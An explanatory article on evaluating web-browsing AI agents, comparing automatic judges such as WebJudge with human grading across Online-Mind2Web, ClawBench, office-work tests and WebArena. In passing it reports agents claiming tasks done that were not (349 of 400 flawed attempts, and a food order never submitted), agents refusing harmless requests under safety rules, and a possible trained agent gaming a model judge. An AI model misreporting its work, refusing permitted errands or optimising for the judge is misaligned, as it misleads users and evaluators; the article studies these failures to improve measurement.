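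WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes report results they never achieved. Running on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs. The success rates it gave agents differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average, because successes marked as failures and failures marked as successes partly cancel out. For Operator, it agreed with the human verdict on 83.7% of 300 runs and put the success rate 3 points too low, which works out to 29 successes marked as failures and 20 failures marked as successes. WebJudge is therefore better at estimating an agent's success rate than at finding the runs that failed.

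### Why scores from different judges don't belong in one ranking

WebJudge can run on different language models, and the choice changes the scores. The table shows success rates for the same runs.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
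| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

Operator's score rises by 13.5 points when GPT-4o replaces o4-mini as the judge, even though the agent's actions are the same. Applying the same correction to every agent would not be enough, because each judge's error varies by agent. GPT-4o overestimates Operator by 10.5 points and Claude 3.7 by 3.4, while o4-mini underestimates them by 3 and 9. Human judges put Operator 5 points ahead of Claude 3.7, and the two automatic judges put it 11 or 12 points ahead.

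The OSU NLP Group therefore keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading. It asks developers to use o4-mini for automatic grading, to start each task on the specified website, and to leave the agent's own statements out of the record that WebJudge receives.

### Live scores up to late 2026

The highest score on Princeton's leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web is 42.3%, from SeeAct with GPT-5. GPT-5 also has a score of 32.0%, apparently with Browser-Use, the other agent program on the list. Each score comes from a single run, but a gap of ten points over 300 tasks is too large to be due to chance alone, so the program around the model evidently matters a great deal. The scores are out of date, since the newest model on the list is from August 2025 and Princeton has paused adding new ones.

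In December 2026, the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a family of visual web agents (Wiggers, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, 2026). Developers can download the weights in three sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters. *MolmoWeb 2* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a French summary of the announcement, reports that the largest version scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 70.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

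These three scores can be compared, although MolmoWeb 2's lead over GLM-5.3-Flash is only about 14 tasks. Comparing them with Operator's 61.3% from human graders is much riskier. If GPT-6 Luna were as lenient as GPT-4o was towards Operator, MolmoWeb 2's 75.3% would correspond to about 65% with human graders, barely ahead of Operator. If it were as strict as o4-mini was towards Claude 3.7, the human figure would be about 84%, far ahead of Operator.

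MolmoWeb 2's training method is another reason to want human grades. The agent practised on live websites, and a model judged each complete attempt, so it could have learned to produce runs that a model judge would pass even where a person would find a mistake. If that happened, a second automatic judge that misses similar mistakes wouldn't reveal it.

The number of attempts can matter even more than the judge. An earlier model, *MolmoWeb 8B*, scored 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web with one attempt per task and 60.5% with four. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success on every task, the model would have solved 82% of tasks within four attempts. The gap suggests that it kept failing on the same tasks, where retrying helps little.

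### Office work and everyday errands

By late 2026, the best models no longer had trouble clicking on the right thing, at least in familiar programs. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked only from screenshots, and a program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and five models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited.

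In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. For someone renting a van, such a report is worse than the agent getting stuck, because nothing prompts the customer to check the dates.

The 98% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks completed without an error. The agents also worked in three well-known programs, with their files ready and no shop trying to block bots. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 tasks closer to everyday errands, which involve 144 live platforms and end with a purchase, a booking, an application or another submission.

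ClawBench lets the agent make the final click on a booking, which Mind2Web's workers had to fake. For each task, a person first completes it and identifies the request that the browser sends at the end. When an agent triggers the same request, a browser extension saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website. A model then compares the agent's run and the saved contents with the person's solution. The agent may take different steps as long as it submits equivalent information.

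Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, the most of the eight models, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. The best result on travel tasks was 30.8% (4 of 13). Sixty-eight tasks were not completed by any model.

Many failures had little to do with finding an element. Websites blocked agents as bots, and some agents refused harmless requests because of their safety rules. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation and stopped there. 机器之心's *33%！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, describes a food order in which GPT-5.4 put a Big Mac in the cart, wrote that both items were correct and never submitted the order. In another purchase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped after 121 browser actions, halfway through typing the street address.

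GPT-5.4's score needs particular caution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that their automatic judge, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with people on 85.0% of GPT-5.4's runs. But the judge passed 10 runs, people passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so by these figures they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's own runs, the same calculation gives 47 that both passed, out of 51 and 53, so its headline score of 33.3% is much more reliable.

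TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard also covers a newer set of 130 tasks, and it scores whether the agent reached the right final request separately from whether that request contained the right information. In May 2026 it listed one model, which reached the right final request in 63 tasks but sent the right information in only 24 of them. In the other 39, the agent made an error in the form. The minivan booked from April 8 would be a failure of this kind.

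The models tested on ClawBench are older than those that scored 98% on office work, so part of the gap between the two tests may have closed. Results from ShellBench, a test released in November 2026, suggest that some of it remains. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents with leading models fail to complete about four in ten ShellBench tasks. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes the 100 tasks as derived from patterns in real, anonymized interactions with AI. They use emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets instead of live websites, so bot protection can't explain the failures. Short requests in untidy workspaces probably account for some of them.

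Mind2Web mostly measures whether an agent picks the right element, but errors of that kind now seem to explain few of the best models' failures on longer tasks. Even with a perfect answer key, the score would be a poor measure of whether an agent submits a form or notices a wrong date in it.

### Measures between snapshots and live websites

Some tests let an agent's actions take effect but give researchers more control than a live website would. WebArena, for example, consists of working websites that researchers host themselves, and it uses fixed rules to check the outcome. The same outcome always gets the same score, but the rules can miss a success that their author didn't foresee.

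AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It contains 1,302 agent runs from five tests, with human verdicts. *An Illusion of Progress?* reprints success rates for up to four agents on three of the tests. In all 11 comparisons, the rules gave a lower success rate than the human verdicts, by an average of 9.8 percentage points. On WebArena, people judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7's runs successful, while 30.8% were successful under the rules.

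When the rules reported a success on WebArena, people agreed 79% of the time. Together with the success rates, this implies that the rules recognised only about half of the real successes, assuming a similar number of runs for each agent. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, with success rates of 29.5% and 25.6%, whereas people rated GPT-4o higher, at 42.3% to 33.3%.

An automatic judge isn't always a better choice, because its accuracy can vary between tests and needs to be checked on each one. WebJudge with o4-mini came within 3.8 points of the human scores on Online-Mind2Web, but on these runs its success rates were 10.5 points too low on average.

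A recovery rate measures an ability that snapshots don't test. It can be defined as the share of runs containing a wrong action that still reach the goal. One of ClawBench's tasks is an insurance quote form of about 40 screens. According to 机器之心, the website rejected a Canadian postcode that Qwen 3.5 had entered and later a date in the wrong format, but the model corrected both and submitted the form. An offline test would have counted the two errors and missed the corrections.

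The effect on whole tasks can be large. Let p be the chance that an action is right and r the chance that a wrong one does no lasting harm:

```
effective step rate = p + (1 - p) × r
```

For tasks of 7.3 steps, if p is 70% and r is zero, the agent completes about 7% of them. If r is 50%, the effective success rate per step is 85% and the agent completes about 30%.

The results from Zheng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r. Of their 90 tasks, 37 have one to four actions, 35 have five to nine and 18 have ten to eighteen. If these groups have typical lengths of 3, 7 and 13 actions, and steps are independent, the step success rates predict the strict offline whole-task results to within 1.5 points for all four systems. Running the same calculation backwards from the live results gives the effective step rate each system would have needed to produce those results.

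| System | Steps right, snapshots (p) | Effective step rate needed for the live result | Mismatches without lasting harm (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 44.5% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 29.7% | 65% | 50% |
| SeeAct, text options | 37.9% | 84% | 74% |
| SeeAct, matched by hand | 63.0% | 89% | 70% |

About three-quarters of Flan-T5-XL's wrong answers seem to have been real mistakes it couldn't correct, compared with about a quarter of SeeAct's. The typical lengths are invented and the live results rest on few tasks, so only the large differences deserve trust. The estimate also can't separate harmless alternatives, such as entering the dates before the city, from mistakes the agent corrected. A recovery rate from live runs would count only the corrected mistakes, but someone would first have to decide which actions were wrong.

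### What live tests lose

A page snapshot from 2023 still gives an agent the same test, but the live website may not. Sites change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and vary by region. When a task stops working, Online-Mind2Web replaces it with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from a year apart may be based on a slightly different set of tasks and very different pages.

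Live runs are also expensive and slow. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for one pass through all 153 tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give cost as a reason for reporting few repeated trials, which makes the results less certain. Princeton warns that its leaderboard counted some model responses twice, which doubled the reported cost for some entries but not others, so costs there can be hard to compare. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

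The cause of a failure is also harder to find on a live website. In an offline test, each wrong answer comes from a single decision. On a live website, an agent may fail at the payment page because of a date it chose ten steps earlier, or because the site has blocked it. Models with similar scores on ClawBench can fail in very different ways. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit on 69 of its 153 runs, GPT-5.4 quit 85 of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle on 131. ClawBench saves video, screenshots, network traffic, messages and browser actions for every run so that researchers can trace the causes. Half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs contain 120 or more browser actions to look through.
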